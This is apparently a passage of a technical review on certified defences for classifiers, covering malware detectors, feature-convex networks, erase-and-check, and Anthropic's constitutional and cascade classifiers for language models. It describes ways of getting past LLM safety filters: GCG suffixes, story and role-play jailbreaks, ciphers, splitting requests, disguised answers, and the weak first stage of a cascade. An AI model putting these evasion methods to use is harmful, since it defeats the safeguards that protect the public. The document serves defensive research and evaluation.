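An ordinary neural network instead combines these strings by addition, which Herzog and colleagues call sum-pooling. Each unit in its first layer adds up the weights it gives to the strings in the app. Suppose one unit gives +5 to a string associated with fraudulent text messages and −1 to each of several strings from harmless games. If an attacker adds six of the harmless strings, the total falls to −1 and the unit switches off, so it passes no trace of the suspicious string to later layers.

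MalSets uses max-pooling instead. It converts each string s into 200 numbers, φ₁(s) to φ₂₀₀(s), and keeps only the largest value of each number across the app's set of strings S:

> r_j(S) = the largest φ_j(s) among all strings s in S.

The suspicious string's 5 now survives any number of harmless additions. But an attacker can still raise other numbers, and if the final layer treats some of those as signs of innocence, the score will fall. In tests of a version with an unrestricted final layer, an attacker who knew the model evaded it 96.5% of the time. MalSets therefore uses only non-negative weights w_j in the final layer, which Herzog and colleagues call a monotone head:

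> score(S) = b + w₁r₁(S) + … + w₂₀₀r₂₀₀(S), where b is a constant.

Adding strings can't lower any r_j, and raising an r_j can't lower the score, so the detector is monotone.

MalSets would keep its guarantee if it summed the numbers φ_j(s) instead of max-pooling them. The numbers are never negative, so adding strings could never lower a total. A version that used sums was never evaded either. Max-pooling mainly improves accuracy, because it keeps many slightly suspicious strings from adding up to a high score in a large harmless app.

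MalSets also loses less accuracy because it can use strings that weren't in its training data. The other detectors in the study use a fixed list of 10,000 strings, which covers only about 27% of a typical app's strings. With that list, 32% of malware had a benign counterpart with all the same recorded features and more. A monotone detector can't flag such malware without also flagging the benign app. Neither can any other detector that withstands all additions, since an attacker could add the missing features to make the two look identical. When the detector uses every string, the share of such malware falls to 3%.

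The test data contained 224,965 apps from the Google Play store, about a tenth of them malware. Each detector trained on apps from 2021 and then learned from 400 newly labelled apps a month. The results cover July 2022 to December 2024. Attackers could add up to 100 code fragments taken from benign apps. The researchers simulated the effect of each fragment on the app's features instead of rebuilding every app.

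| Attack | How it chooses fragments | Average evasion of non-monotone detectors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blind random | at random from all 33,280 fragments | 62% |
| Informed random | at random from those that add a feature the detector reads | 83% |
| AdvDroidZero | by a search guided by the detector's responses | 61% |
| EvadeDroid | at random, keeping those that lower the score | 90% |
| APG | by picking the most effective one, with full knowledge of the model | 96% |

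None of these attacks evaded MalSets. The next table compares detectors by F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. A score of 100 is perfect. The last column gives scores for detectors whose monthly training data included malware altered by APG.

| Detector | No attack | APG attack | APG attack, with retraining on altered malware |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
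| MalSets with an unrestricted final layer | 48.1 | 2.3 | 36.7 |
| DRMD, a neural network | 43.6 | 0.0 | 32.3 |
| MalSets | 38.4 | 38.4 | 38.4 |
| Random forest | 38.3 | 0.0 | 7.5 |
| RAMDA, a neural network built to resist attacks | 36.3 | 15.2 | 25.2 |
| Monotone decision trees, adapted from Incer and colleagues | 23.9 | 23.9 | 23.9 |

MalSets is much better than the earlier monotone detectors, and no other detector matches it under attack, but its monotone head lowers its F1 score by a fifth when nobody is attacking. Retraining recovers most of what the unrestricted version loses, leaving MalSets less than 2 points ahead. The lead grows to 8 points if attackers keep adding fragments until the detector's confidence in its benign verdict is too high for the app to be sent to an analyst for labeling. An operator who expects few attacks might reasonably prefer the unrestricted version, or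 run both, a combination Herzog and colleagues didn't test.

All of these scores are low, partly because the apps changed so much over the test period. F1 also doesn't hold the false positive rate fixed, so an operator can't tell from the table which detector would catch the most malware under a given cap on that rate.

### Attackers who do more than add

To evade a monotonic classifier, an attacker must remove something suspicious, which may break the malware. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) describes an attack designed to avoid this problem. A malicious PDF contains an exploit, which is content that takes advantage of a flaw in the software that opens the file. Deleting objects from the file could destroy the exploit, so the attack combines deletions with moving the exploit to another place in the file where it will still run.

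Spammers can take the simpler route of disguising a suspicious word. In the four-word example, changing "prize" to "pr1ze" lowers the score by 3 points, and people can still understand the message. Malware authors can compress or encrypt a program so that a scanner can't read the suspicious parts until the program runs. Herzog and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can remove or obscure features in Android apps, but don't test these attacks. They also warn that monotonicity doesn't stop an attacker from tampering with the training data, for example by adding malicious features to benign apps.

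A monotone defence can still be worthwhile if deleting or rewriting content takes attackers more effort than adding it. For spam, the difference may be small, since swapping a letter is as easy as adding a word.

### Does text have the right structure?

Adding unused code to malware doesn't stop the malicious code from running, but adding words to a text can change what the rest of it means. "I am going to kill him tonight" may be a threat, but it is harmless in an essay that attributes the line to a character in a play. A monotone filter that flags the sentence alone must also flag the essay. The two spam filters above may have lost so much accuracy partly because innocent words are useful evidence about an email.

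Long documents make false positives more common, since a monotone filter must flag any document containing a part that it would flag alone. Suppose a filter wrongly flags one harmless paragraph in 1,000. If errors in different paragraphs are independent, it will flag at least 9.5% of harmless 100-paragraph documents.

The protection also depends on what counts as an addition. Inserting a space in the middle of "prize" adds a character but removes a word, so a filter that is monotone in words doesn't protect against it. Inserting "not" keeps every existing word but can reverse a sentence's meaning.

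Monotonicity suits filters on a language model's outputs better than filters on users' requests. Working instructions for making a nerve agent are just as usable inside a short story, so there is little reason to let the story lower an output's score. The text surrounding a user's request may be a genuine explanation or a pretext, but a monotone filter cannot let it lower the score in either case. Erase-and-check, a defence for language models described in the next section, instead deletes parts of a prompt and checks what remains.

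## What guarantees against false negatives can be proved for images and text?

Researchers can prove that some image classifiers will keep flagging a harmful input after any change up to a certain size. For text, they can prove that if a filter catches a prompt, it will still catch it after an attacker adds a limited number of tokens. Both guarantees are easier to produce when only harmful inputs need protection. Neither guarantee applies when an attacker rewords or translates a request.

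### Why protecting one class is cheaper

To certify a harmful input, a developer must prove that its score stays above the threshold whatever the attacker does, which requires a lower bound on the score. An upper bound is needed only to certify benign inputs. A developer who needs only lower bounds can therefore choose a type of score whose lower bounds are easy to calculate, even if its upper bounds are hard to calculate.

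Pfrommer and colleagues chose convex functions for this reason. The graph of a convex function curves upwards, so it never falls below any of its tangents. Suppose a classifier gives an input x the score x² − 4 and flags it when the score is positive, so when x is above 2 or below −2. At the harmful input x = 3, the score is 5 and the slope is 6. The tangent there falls to zero at a distance of 5/6, or about 0.83, so the score must still be positive anywhere closer than that. The true boundary is 1 away, slightly farther than the certificate guarantees.

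The same method fails for benign inputs. At x = 1, the score is −3 and the slope is 2. The tangent reaches zero at x = 2.5, but the score reaches zero at x = 2, so a certificate based on the tangent would be false. Only a straight line has tangents that bound it from both sides. A classifier with certificates this easy to compute for both classes would therefore have to be linear, which is too simple for most tasks.

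### Feature-convex networks

Pfrommer and colleagues' classifier passes the input x through a simple feature map φ, then through a convex neural network g, and flags the input when the resulting score S is positive. The certificate depends on S, K and G. K is the Lipschitz constant of φ, the largest factor by which φ can stretch the distance between two inputs. G is the steepness of g at φ(x). The gradient of g there lists how quickly the score changes with each feature, and G is the gradient's size, measured in the dual norm, which is the one that matches the chosen measure of distance.

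Suppose an attacker moves x by a distance D. The features then move by at most K · D. Because g lies above its tangent, this can lower the score by at most G · K · D, even if the features move in the worst possible direction. Therefore

> score after the attack ≥ S − G · K · D.

The right-hand side is positive, and the classifier still flags the input, whenever D is less than

> r = S / (K · G).

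Suppose an image has a score of 3, φ has a Lipschitz constant of √2 (about 1.41), and the gradient has a norm of 1.5. The certified radius is then 3 / (1.41 × 1.5), or about 1.41. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and we use straight-line distance, turning one black pixel white moves the image by 1. That is less than the certified radius, so no such change can get this image past the classifier.

A developer can make g convex by using standard ReLU units and forbidding negative weights after the first layer. Because the first layer can still have negative weights, a feature-convex network can treat some features as evidence that an input is harmless, which the monotone detectors in the previous section cannot do. Its guarantee covers every kind of change up to a limited size, whereas a monotone detector's guarantee covers only additions, but of any size.

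The table compares feature-convex networks with other certified classifiers on four two-class tasks. Pfrommer and colleagues set each threshold so that accuracy was about the same on both classes. Gaussian smoothing is the standard form of randomized smoothing, the noise-and-vote method described earlier.

| Task | Accuracy, feature-convex | Accuracy, other methods | Seconds per certificate, feature-convex | Seconds per certificate, Gaussian smoothing |
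| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, 3 or 8 | 99.0% | 98.4–100% | 0.0016 | 2.2 |
| Malimg, malware shown as images | 97.9% | 97.7–98.6% | 0.0030 | 112 |
| Fashion-MNIST, shirt or T-shirt | 83.1% | 79.4–87.5% | 0.0018 | 2.4 |
| CIFAR-10, cat or dog | 68.0% | 61.6–76.1% | 0.0018 | 5.8 |

Computing a certificate for the feature-convex network takes only one forward pass and one backward pass. The certificate holds with certainty, whereas certificates from randomized smoothing hold only with high probability.

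When Pfrommer and colleagues measured an attack by its total change across all pixels, their radii were similar to or larger than those of every other method. On Malimg, they were about 100 times as large as those from smoothing. The dual norm for this distance is the largest entry in the gradient, which is small in a big image because no single pixel matters much. For straight-line distance, their radii were generally a little smaller than those from Gaussian smoothing. When the attacker could change every pixel by a small amount, a specialised network gave much larger radii than theirs on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

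These thresholds are far too low for most safety filters. A balanced accuracy of 97.9% on Malimg means a false positive rate of about 2%, and the rate on cats and dogs would be 32%. Raising the threshold to cap false positives at 0.1% would subtract the same amount from every score and so shrink every certified radius.

### The limits of convexity

A classifier with a convex score and no feature map must classify any blend of two benign inputs as benign. This works if the benign inputs form a cluster with harmful ones in a ring around it. But if the benign inputs surround the harmful ones, no such score can separate the classes, because some blends of benign inputs fall among the harmful ones.

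To solve this, Pfrommer and colleagues used the feature map φ(x) = (x − μ, |x − μ|), where μ is the average colour of the training images. The absolute values give the network each pixel's distance from the average, so it can separate a central cluster from a ring whichever one is harmful. The drawback is the factor K in the denominator, which shrinks the radius.

They found that some convex network could classify every cat and dog training image correctly without a feature map, because no blend of the dog images came close to reproducing any cat image. The network they trained without a feature map was only 73.4% accurate on the training images and 57.3% accurate on new ones. Better training methods may raise the training accuracy. But in high enough dimensions a convex score can separate even random points, so a perfect fit would not be evidence of good performance on new images.

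The Malimg result is also less relevant to real malware than it seems. Licences generally prevent researchers from sharing benign programs, so the test was to tell one family of malware from 24 others. A radius of r guarantees that an attacker who overwrites up to r bytes will fail, but inserting a single byte near the start of a file shifts every later byte by one, which can count as a very large change. Pfrommer and colleagues expect little immediate practical effect, since reordering unrelated instructions can exceed the radius.

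Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, certify a malware detector against insertions, deletions and substitutions. Their detector makes about a thousand copies of a file, deletes bytes at random from each, and flags the file if enough of the shortened copies look malicious. If it deletes each byte with probability p, an attacker must make more than

> r = log(1 + ν − μ) / log p

edits to evade it, where μ is the share of copies that look malicious and ν is the share needed for a flag. An edited byte can affect only the copies in which it survives. The chance that all r edited bytes disappear from a copy is pʳ, so the attacker can lower μ by at most 1 − pʳ.

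If p is 99.5% and 95% of the copies look malicious, the certificate covers 119 edits when the detector needs half of the copies to agree and 459 when it needs only 5%. The lower threshold shortens the certificates of benign files and causes more false positives, but Huang and colleagues argue that attackers have little reason to target benign files. For 91% of files, their detector gave the correct classification and a certificate of at least 128 bytes. However, 128 bytes is small compared with the unused section that malware authors can often add to a program.

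### Erase-and-check

Attackers of language models often add text to a harmful request without changing the request itself. GCG, a widely used automated attack, searches for a string of tokens that will make a model comply when it follows the request. The string usually looks like gibberish. Kumar and colleagues designed erase-and-check to undo such additions. It works with any filter that can label a prompt harmful or safe:

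1. Check the whole prompt with the filter.
2. Erase the last token and check what remains, then erase the last two, and so on up to d tokens.
3. Flag the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions.

Suppose the filter flags a request P, and an attacker adds a suffix of k tokens, where k is at most d. Erasing the last k tokens leaves exactly P, so erase-and-check flags the full prompt. This holds whichever tokens the attacker chooses, even if the attacker knows the defence.

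Erase-and-check therefore misses disguised requests at no higher a rate than the filter misses undisguised ones. As with the monotone classifiers in the previous section, Kumar and colleagues only had to test the filter on plain harmful requests to certify it. On requests from a collection called AdvBench, a filter based on the language model Llama 2 caught 92% of 520, and DistilBERT, a much smaller model that they trained for the task, caught all 120 in its test set. The proof extends these rates to disguised requests, but they are still estimates. With no misses in 120 requests, the true miss rate could be as high as 2.5% at 95% confidence.

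The guarantee matters because the filter is fragile on its own. When Kumar and colleagues adapted GCG to attack the DistilBERT filter directly, 12 added tokens cut its detection rate from 100% to zero.

Attackers can also put their tokens in the middle of a request. The same proof works if erase-and-check tries erasing every possible set of added tokens, but the number of versions to check grows quickly. The table gives this number for a 15-token request with 20 added tokens (n = 35, d = 20).

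| Where the added tokens can be | Number of versions to check | With n = 35, d = 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At the end | d + 1 | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | nd − d(d − 1)/2 + 1 | 511 |
| Scattered anywhere | sum of n!/(i!(n − i)!) for i from 0 to d | 29 billion |

For scattered tokens, Kumar and colleagues could erase at most six. At that limit, the DistilBERT version took an average of 28 seconds per prompt on safe prompts that averaged 14 tokens, and many real prompts are hundreds of times longer.

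They also tried faster methods that check only some of the versions. Checking a random 30% of the suffix erasures caught more than 90% of GCG attacks. Repeatedly erasing the token whose removal most raised the harmfulness score caught 94% after nine rounds and wrongly flagged less than 4% of safe prompts. These methods have no certificate, so a suffix designed to beat them might succeed more often than GCG's did.

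### The cost in false positives

Every extra check is another chance to flag a safe prompt by mistake. If the filter wrongly flags 0.5% of safe texts and its errors are independent, 21 checks will flag 1 − 0.995²¹, or about 10%, of safe prompts, and 511 checks will flag about 92%. Keeping false positives below 0.1% with 21 independent checks would require a filter that wrongly flags only about one safe text in 20,000.

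In practice, the errors aren't independent, because the versions of a prompt share most of their text. With up to 20 tokens erased from the end, the Llama 2 version passed 97% of safe prompts and the DistilBERT version passed 98%. To achieve this, Kumar and colleagues trained DistilBERT on shortened safe prompts and told Llama 2 to answer "not harmful" if a request was too short and incomplete to judge.

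Their safe prompts were also easy to classify. ChatGPT wrote them, and typical ones asked about supply and demand or the life of Marie Curie. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreaks and defences, reports a harder test on XSTest, a set of prompts that includes harmless questions with alarming wording. Erase-and-check raised the share of safe questions that Llama 3.1 refused from 8% with no defence to 46.8%.

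Some of these false positives are unavoidable. Suppose a filter flags "How do I make a bomb", and the operator wants a guarantee that adding a word will never get this request past the filter. The operator must then also flag "How do I make a bomb shelter", which adds one word. Erase-and-check flags only the prompts that its guarantee requires it to flag, so no other method can give the same guarantee for the same filter's verdicts with fewer false positives. The operator can reduce them only by improving the filter or accepting a weaker guarantee, such as one for shorter suffixes.

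### Why one flag works better than a vote

Kumar and colleagues compared their rule with a version of randomized smoothing that checks the same shortened prompts but flags the full prompt only if the filter flags most of them. Suppose d is 20 and the attacker adds 12 tokens. Of the 21 versions, 12 still contain part of the suffix, and in the worst case the filter passes all of them. Those 12 are a majority, so the vote can miss the attack even if the filter flags the original request.

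In general, a vote can't certify a suffix longer than d/2 tokens, and the limit is often lower because the filter must also flag versions that have lost part of the request. Erase-and-check needs only one version to look harmful, so it can certify suffixes of up to d tokens.

The vote is symmetrical, so it also gives safe prompts some protection against being flagged. Under erase-and-check, by contrast, anyone who could add text to a safe prompt could easily get it flagged. Kumar and colleagues accept this because they assume nobody would want to get a safe prompt flagged.

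Smoothing can cover changes that erase-and-check can't, such as replacing words. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) gives a general way to calculate guarantees for smoothed defences. It treats the attacker's task as a knapsack problem, which means choosing items to maximise total value within a weight limit. If the filter scores each noisy copy between 0 and 1, the solution is to take the items with the highest ratio of value to weight first. The same reasoning underlies the Neyman-Pearson lemma's rule for choosing which inputs to flag. These guarantees apply only within a set distance of the original prompt.

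### Verifying the last step of a guardrail

Another approach describes harmful inputs by how a model represents them instead of by their text. A typical guardrail classifier uses a language model to turn a prompt into a list of numbers, called activations, which a final layer converts into a score between 0 and 1. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) check whether this final layer flags every point in a region around the activations of known harmful prompts.

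The final layer computes σ(w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b), where the x's are the activations, the w's are weights, b is a constant and σ is the sigmoid function, which rises steadily from 0 to 1. Suppose the region is a box in which each xᵢ lies between lᵢ and uᵢ. The lowest score in the box comes from setting xᵢ to lᵢ wherever wᵢ is positive and to uᵢ wherever it is negative:

> z_min = min(w₁l₁, w₁u₁) + … + min(w_d l_d, w_d u_d) + b.

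Each term depends on only one activation, so minimising the terms separately minimises their sum. The score increases with the sum, so if the score at the minimising corner, σ(z_min), is above the threshold, the layer flags every point in the box. A two-sided certificate would also need a second region for benign prompts and the highest score within it.

For example, a classifier might use two activations with weights 2 and −1, no constant, and a threshold of 0.5. If x₁ runs from 1 to 3 and x₂ from 0 to 1, the worst corner is (1, 1), where the sum is 1 and the score is 0.73, so the classifier flags every point in the box. If x₂ runs up to 3 instead, the worst corner is (1, 3), where the sum is −1 and the score is 0.27. The box now has a hole, a point the classifier would pass, though there may be no harmful prompt near that corner.

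Kezins and colleagues tried to limit this empty space by rotating each box to fit the data and by using several smaller boxes. They trained three classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1, and built the boxes from 10,000 harmful prompts in ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-generated hate speech. They found holes in all three classifiers, whether they used one box or several.

Some of the 10,000 prompts scored far below the thresholds, so the holes aren't just empty corners. The lowest scores were 0.07 for BERT (threshold 0.48), 0.002 for GPT-2 (0.37) and 0.003 for Llama (0.80). A single box around all of the prompts was therefore bound to fail. Running the classifiers on the same prompts would have found these failures without any proof, along with the text of each missed prompt, which nobody can recover from a point in activation space.

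Kezins and colleagues also fitted bell curves to the harmful activations and calculated how much of the fitted distribution each classifier would flag. They call this share coverage. If the sum inside the sigmoid has mean m and standard deviation s under one of these curves, the share above a threshold τ is

> Φ( (m − ln(τ / (1 − τ))) / s ),

where Φ is the area under a standard bell curve up to that point. With several curves, coverage is a weighted average of these shares.

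The table compares coverage with results on 100 harmful and 100 benign test prompts. The "balanced" threshold gave the best trade-off between the two error rates. The "pessimistic" threshold is the lowest score among the harmful test prompts, so it misses none of them.

| Classifier and threshold | Coverage | Harmful prompts missed | Benign prompts flagged | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
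| BERT, balanced (0.48) | 55% | 14% | 6% | 90% |
| BERT, pessimistic (0.13) | 100% | 0% | 59% | 70.5% |
| GPT-2, balanced (0.37) | 90% | 15% | 25% | 80% |
| GPT-2, pessimistic (0.15) | 98% | 0% | 83% | 58.5% |
| Llama 3.1, both (0.80) | 80% | 0% | 3% | 98.5% |

At the pessimistic threshold, GPT-2 catches every harmful test prompt but also flags 83% of benign ones, so its accuracy is only 58.5%. BERT must flag 59% of benign prompts to catch every harmful one. The guarantee of no misses holds only for the 100 test prompts, because both classifiers gave scores below these thresholds to some of the 10,000 prompts used to build the regions.

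Coverage is also a poor guide to how well the classifiers performed. Llama caught every harmful test prompt but had 80% coverage, and BERT caught 86% with 55% coverage. These gaps are too large to be due to chance in a sample of 100. Either the bell curves fit the activations badly or the test prompts were easier than the rest. Counting how many of the 10,000 prompts score above each threshold would give a simpler estimate that doesn't depend on the curves.

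### What a region of activations covers

A certified region is useful only if real harmful prompts fall inside it. For Llama, a single box built from 9,900 harmful prompts contained 23% of the other 100, and using several boxes raised this to at most 28%. Even if the classifier had flagged every point in those boxes, most new harmful prompts would have had no guarantee. GPT-2's single box contained 83%, but it also contained many benign prompts, so certifying it would mean guaranteeing false positives.

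Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, call this mismatch between regions and sentences the embedding gap. Usually only a tiny fraction of the points in a region correspond to real sentences. Smaller regions are easier to verify but contain fewer new sentences. A region can also include sentences with the wrong meaning. In one of their examples, a region for questions about whether the user is talking to a human might also contain "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" A language model produced this sentence as a paraphrase of such a question, but it has a different meaning.

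One remedy is to build each region around a sentence and several rewordings of it, then train the classifier on difficult points inside the region. These regions were easier to verify than simple balls around each sentence and captured more new sentences. But a proof about such a region doesn't guarantee that a new rewording will fall inside it.

The gap is especially serious when someone is attacking. A jailbreak changes the text, which may give the language model activations far from those of the original request. Kezins and colleagues verify only the final layer, so their method places no limit on how far a jailbreak can move the activations. Erase-and-check avoids this problem because its guarantee applies to changes to the text itself.

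### Attacks that no certificate covers

Many jailbreaks have no removable suffix. An attacker might instead wrap a request in a story or spread it over an entire role-play. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested 100 such prompts, mostly from public sources, on six language models. On average, 13.3% of the attacks worked without a defence and 13.2% worked with erase-and-check. The success rate with erase-and-check was the same whether it erased up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt, which is what we would expect if erasing text never uncovers a plain request.

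The results behind this average varied widely between models. Four of the six refused all 100 prompts without a defence, so erase-and-check couldn't improve on them. For the other two, the attack success rate fell from 56% to 43% and from 24% to 20%. For DeepSeek-R1, one of the four that had refused everything, it rose from 0% to 11%. A filter that only blocks prompts can't make a model more compliant, so something else must have differed between those runs. Still, *SoK* also found that jailbreaks could succeed despite erase-and-check. Against Llama 3.1, nine types did so 21% of the time on average, and the most successful type did so 46% of the time.

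Allowing more edits would not make these certificates work for paraphrase or translation. A translated request may have no words in common with the original, so a certificate would have to let the attacker replace every token. That allowance would also include every harmless prompt of the same length, and the filter would have to flag those too. A certificate for paraphrase or translation would need to cover exactly the texts that keep the harmful meaning. Nobody has a formal definition of that set, and recognising its members is the task the classifier is meant to do.

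Another limit may remain under any definition. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves, under a cryptographic assumption, that a filter much faster than the language model it protects cannot catch every harmful prompt. An attacker can hide a request in a puzzle that takes a known amount of computation to solve. The model can run long enough to solve it but the filter can't, so the filter can hardly distinguish the prompt from an ordinary one. The proof constructs a special model that solves the puzzle and otherwise behaves almost exactly like the original. This rules out a fast filter that works for every possible model, but it doesn't show that current models have this weakness. The result is also compatible with erase-and-check, whose guarantee covers only requests that its filter recognises once the added text is removed.

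None of these guarantees covers new kinds of harm, even when nobody disguises them. Feature-convex networks and erase-and-check protect only inputs that the classifier already flags. If the classifier doesn't recognise a request for a new type of weapon as harmful, there is no correct verdict to certify. Kezins and colleagues built their regions from examples of hate speech, so a request for help with a chemical weapon could fall outside all of them, and even a perfect certificate would not cover it.

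## How have filters for language models traded false positives against resistance to attack?

Developers have accepted very different false positive rates depending on what happens after a flag. If the system responds to a flag by writing another sentence, a filter can discard a quarter of harmless text with almost no loss. If a flag means refusing a user, Anthropic has aimed to refuse well under 1% of ordinary traffic. In newer systems, a flag may instead send the exchange to a second classifier or the question to a weaker model.

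### When the system can try again

Redwood Research's injury filter was an early test of how reliable a filter can be when false positives do little harm. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) gave a language model three sentences of a story and had it generate the next one. The filter had to block any sentence that described an injury to a character. If it flagged a sentence, the model generated another, so a false positive used only a little extra computation.

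The first version of the filter learned from 166,210 story excerpts, about 10% of which contained new injuries. Three rounds of adversarial training followed:

1. Contractors wrote passages that they considered injurious but that the filter scored below 0.05. This produced 1,492 training examples.
2. GPT-3 paraphrased these passages, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that the filter passed. This produced another 12,514.
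3. Contractors rewrote passages with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the score. This produced another 4,904.

The attacks supplied harmless near misses for training as well as injurious examples. When other contractors labelled the first batch, they judged only 46% of it injurious.

To set each threshold, Ziegler and colleagues asked people to compare filtered and unfiltered sentences. They chose the lowest value at which they could be confident that people would prefer the filtered sentence at least 48% of the time, where 50% means no difference in quality. The thresholds were all close to 0.002, so the filter discarded any sentence it rated more than about 0.2% likely to be injurious.

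At these thresholds, the filter missed 2 or 3 of 2,447 injurious passages, depending on the version, and flagged about 25% of harmless ones. People preferred the filtered sentences 49.2% to 49.6% of the time, so filtering barely reduced quality. The filter rejected 50% to 60% of the sentences the model proposed, so the model had to write two or three for each one that passed.

The version without adversarial training missed only 2 passages, so the low miss rate came from the threshold. Adversarial training helped when people tried to beat the filter. With the tool, the average time contractors took to find a failure rose from 13 minutes for the first version to 26 minutes for the last. Without the tool, it rose from 20 to 44 minutes. The failures also became milder. In a sample of ten failures from the first version, the worst was about a character losing a hand. The worst from the last version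 only implied that a character's father had died.

A determined attacker could still beat the final filter in less than an hour. Ziegler and colleagues found worse failures than their contractors did, including direct descriptions of injury, partly because they searched differently. The time needed to beat the filter therefore depends heavily on who is attacking.

Generating a new continuation when the filter rejects one works well for stories because a story can continue in many harmless ways. If someone asks a specific chemistry question, every good answer covers the same material, so a filter that flags one answer will probably flag the next. Ziegler and colleagues attribute much of their filter's reliability to its strict threshold, and leave open whether a threshold that strict would be practical for other kinds of writing.

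### When the user gets a refusal

*Constitutional Classifiers*, by Sharma, Tong and colleagues, describes filters that stop Anthropic's models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The training data is based on a "constitution", a list of harmful topics, such as purifying restricted chemicals, and harmless ones, such as high-school chemistry. A language model writes questions and answers on each topic, and other programs translate them, reword them or put them into the form of known jailbreaks. One classifier learns from this material to judge prompts, and another to judge the model's answer as it is being written.

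The second classifier stops the answer as soon as its score passes the threshold, and it can't take back what the user has already seen. The score that matters is therefore the highest one it gives at any point:

> score of an answer = the largest s(first k tokens), over every k up to the answer's length.

Adding innocent text after a harmful passage can't lower this score, just as adding content can't lower a monotone classifier's score. Innocent text before the passage might still lower it. Under this rule, a long harmless answer also has more chances to trigger a false alarm.

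The filters also flag any attempt to teach the model a cipher, whatever the hidden message is. This blocks some harmless puzzles, but it means the filters don't have to decode every new cipher an attacker invents.

The paper's main results come from two different systems.

| | Prototype | Later system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Topics | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
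| Refusals | About 44% of traffic | 0.38 percentage points more than without the filters |
| Attackers | People, for more than 3,000 hours | Automated jailbreaks of kinds left out of training |
| Result | No attack answered all ten test questions | Blocked 95% of attacks, against 14% without the filters |

For the human test, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most questions in a field. None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give, though nine answered more than six at that level. The most successful attackers mostly exploited the grading, either by rewording questions until they were nearly harmless or by obtaining long answers that scored points for breadth. One report that seemed to answer every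 question had worked only because a software error let up to 128 tokens through after a flag.

Neither system combined a low refusal rate with proven resistance to human attackers. The prototype refused too much traffic to be deployed, and human attackers had not tested the later system. Sharma and colleagues also built an intermediate version that refused about 1.74% of traffic. It blocked more attacks than the prototype did on a sample from the human test, but the attackers had designed those attacks to beat the prototype.

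Sharma and colleagues set the later system's thresholds with a version of the Neyman-Pearson approach. They tried many pairs of thresholds, one for each classifier, and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within several limits on false positives. One limit was that the filters could raise the refusal rate on multi-turn WildChat conversations by at most 0.5 percentage points. On 5,000 real conversations, the filters added about 19 refusals. Running them increased computation by 23.7%.

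The filters block people who ask about chemistry more often than other users. They blocked 3.4% of WildChat conversations about chemistry, in addition to the 3.6% that the model itself refused.

Better examples of harmless content made the filters both more resistant to attack and less likely to block harmless requests. Adding the constitution's harmless topics to the training data raised detection of jailbreaks by more than 40%, because the filters could then separate harmful questions from the harmless ones used to set the threshold. But Sharma and colleagues left out the "benign" prompts from their automated attack program because many were so similar to the harmful topics that they made the labels unreliable.

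A filter that misses some questions may still prevent harm if an attacker needs many correct answers. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a project of 50 steps, each of which must succeed. They suppose that a detailed answer gives a 95% chance of completing a step and a half-detailed one gives 50%. Without filters, every answer is detailed, and the project succeeds with probability 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. If the filters reduce 40% of the answers to half detail, the average chance per step falls to 77%, and the project's chance to about 2 in a million. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers would do better, since they can notice a failed step and ask again.

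### When a second classifier takes over

In a cascade, a classifier that needs little compute checks every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier that needs more. The system refuses an exchange only if both classifiers flag it. A false positive at the first stage therefore uses some extra computing time, but the user usually doesn't notice it.

Suppose the first stage flags 10% of benign inputs and misses 1% of harmful ones, while the second, if run on every input, would flag 0.1% and miss 5%. The cascade flags at most 0.1% of benign inputs and misses between 5% and 6% of harmful ones, depending on how many harmful inputs both stages would miss. The first stage should therefore have a low threshold, because the second can correct the first's false positives but never receives the attacks the first misses.

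Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, calculate the cost of a cascade as

> total cost = c₁ + f · c₂,

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of running each stage on an input, and f is the share of harmless inputs that reach the second stage. If the first stage costs a third as much as the second and f is 10%, the cascade costs 43% as much as running the second stage on everything.

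They found that a cascade could be slightly more accurate than its stronger stage alone. The two stages make different mistakes, so a lenient first stage can clear many inputs that the second would wrongly flag while missing few real attacks. But this result comes from a fixed set of attacks. An attacker who can get the weak first stage to classify a prompt as safe with high confidence bypasses the stronger one. By contrast, the malware defence described earlier flags a program if either of two detectors does, so an attacker must evade both, but the false positives of both add up.

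Anthropic adopted a cascade after finding weaknesses in its earlier design. Cunningham and colleagues describe two kinds of attack that got past the earlier design. One splits a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces, and the other gets the model to disguise its answer so that it makes sense only to someone who has seen the prompt. Both can make the model less useful to the attacker. Two attacks that combined these methods reduced Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other.

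The developers built an "exchange classifier", which reads the model's answer together with the prompt. It was more robust than the earlier pair of classifiers but needed 50% more compute, so they turned to cascades. In the first cascade, a small language model passed about 10% of traffic to a larger one. In the production version, the first stage is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of activations that the protected model produces anyway. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic, more than 100 times the share that the system refuses, to a separate language model. The system then decides using a weighted average of both scores.

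Cunningham and colleagues paid people to try to make each system answer eight questions about weapons. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the system to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. The vulnerability discovery rate is the number of such attacks per thousand attacker queries.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Rate per thousand queries | Production traffic refused | Relative cost |
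| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier design | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
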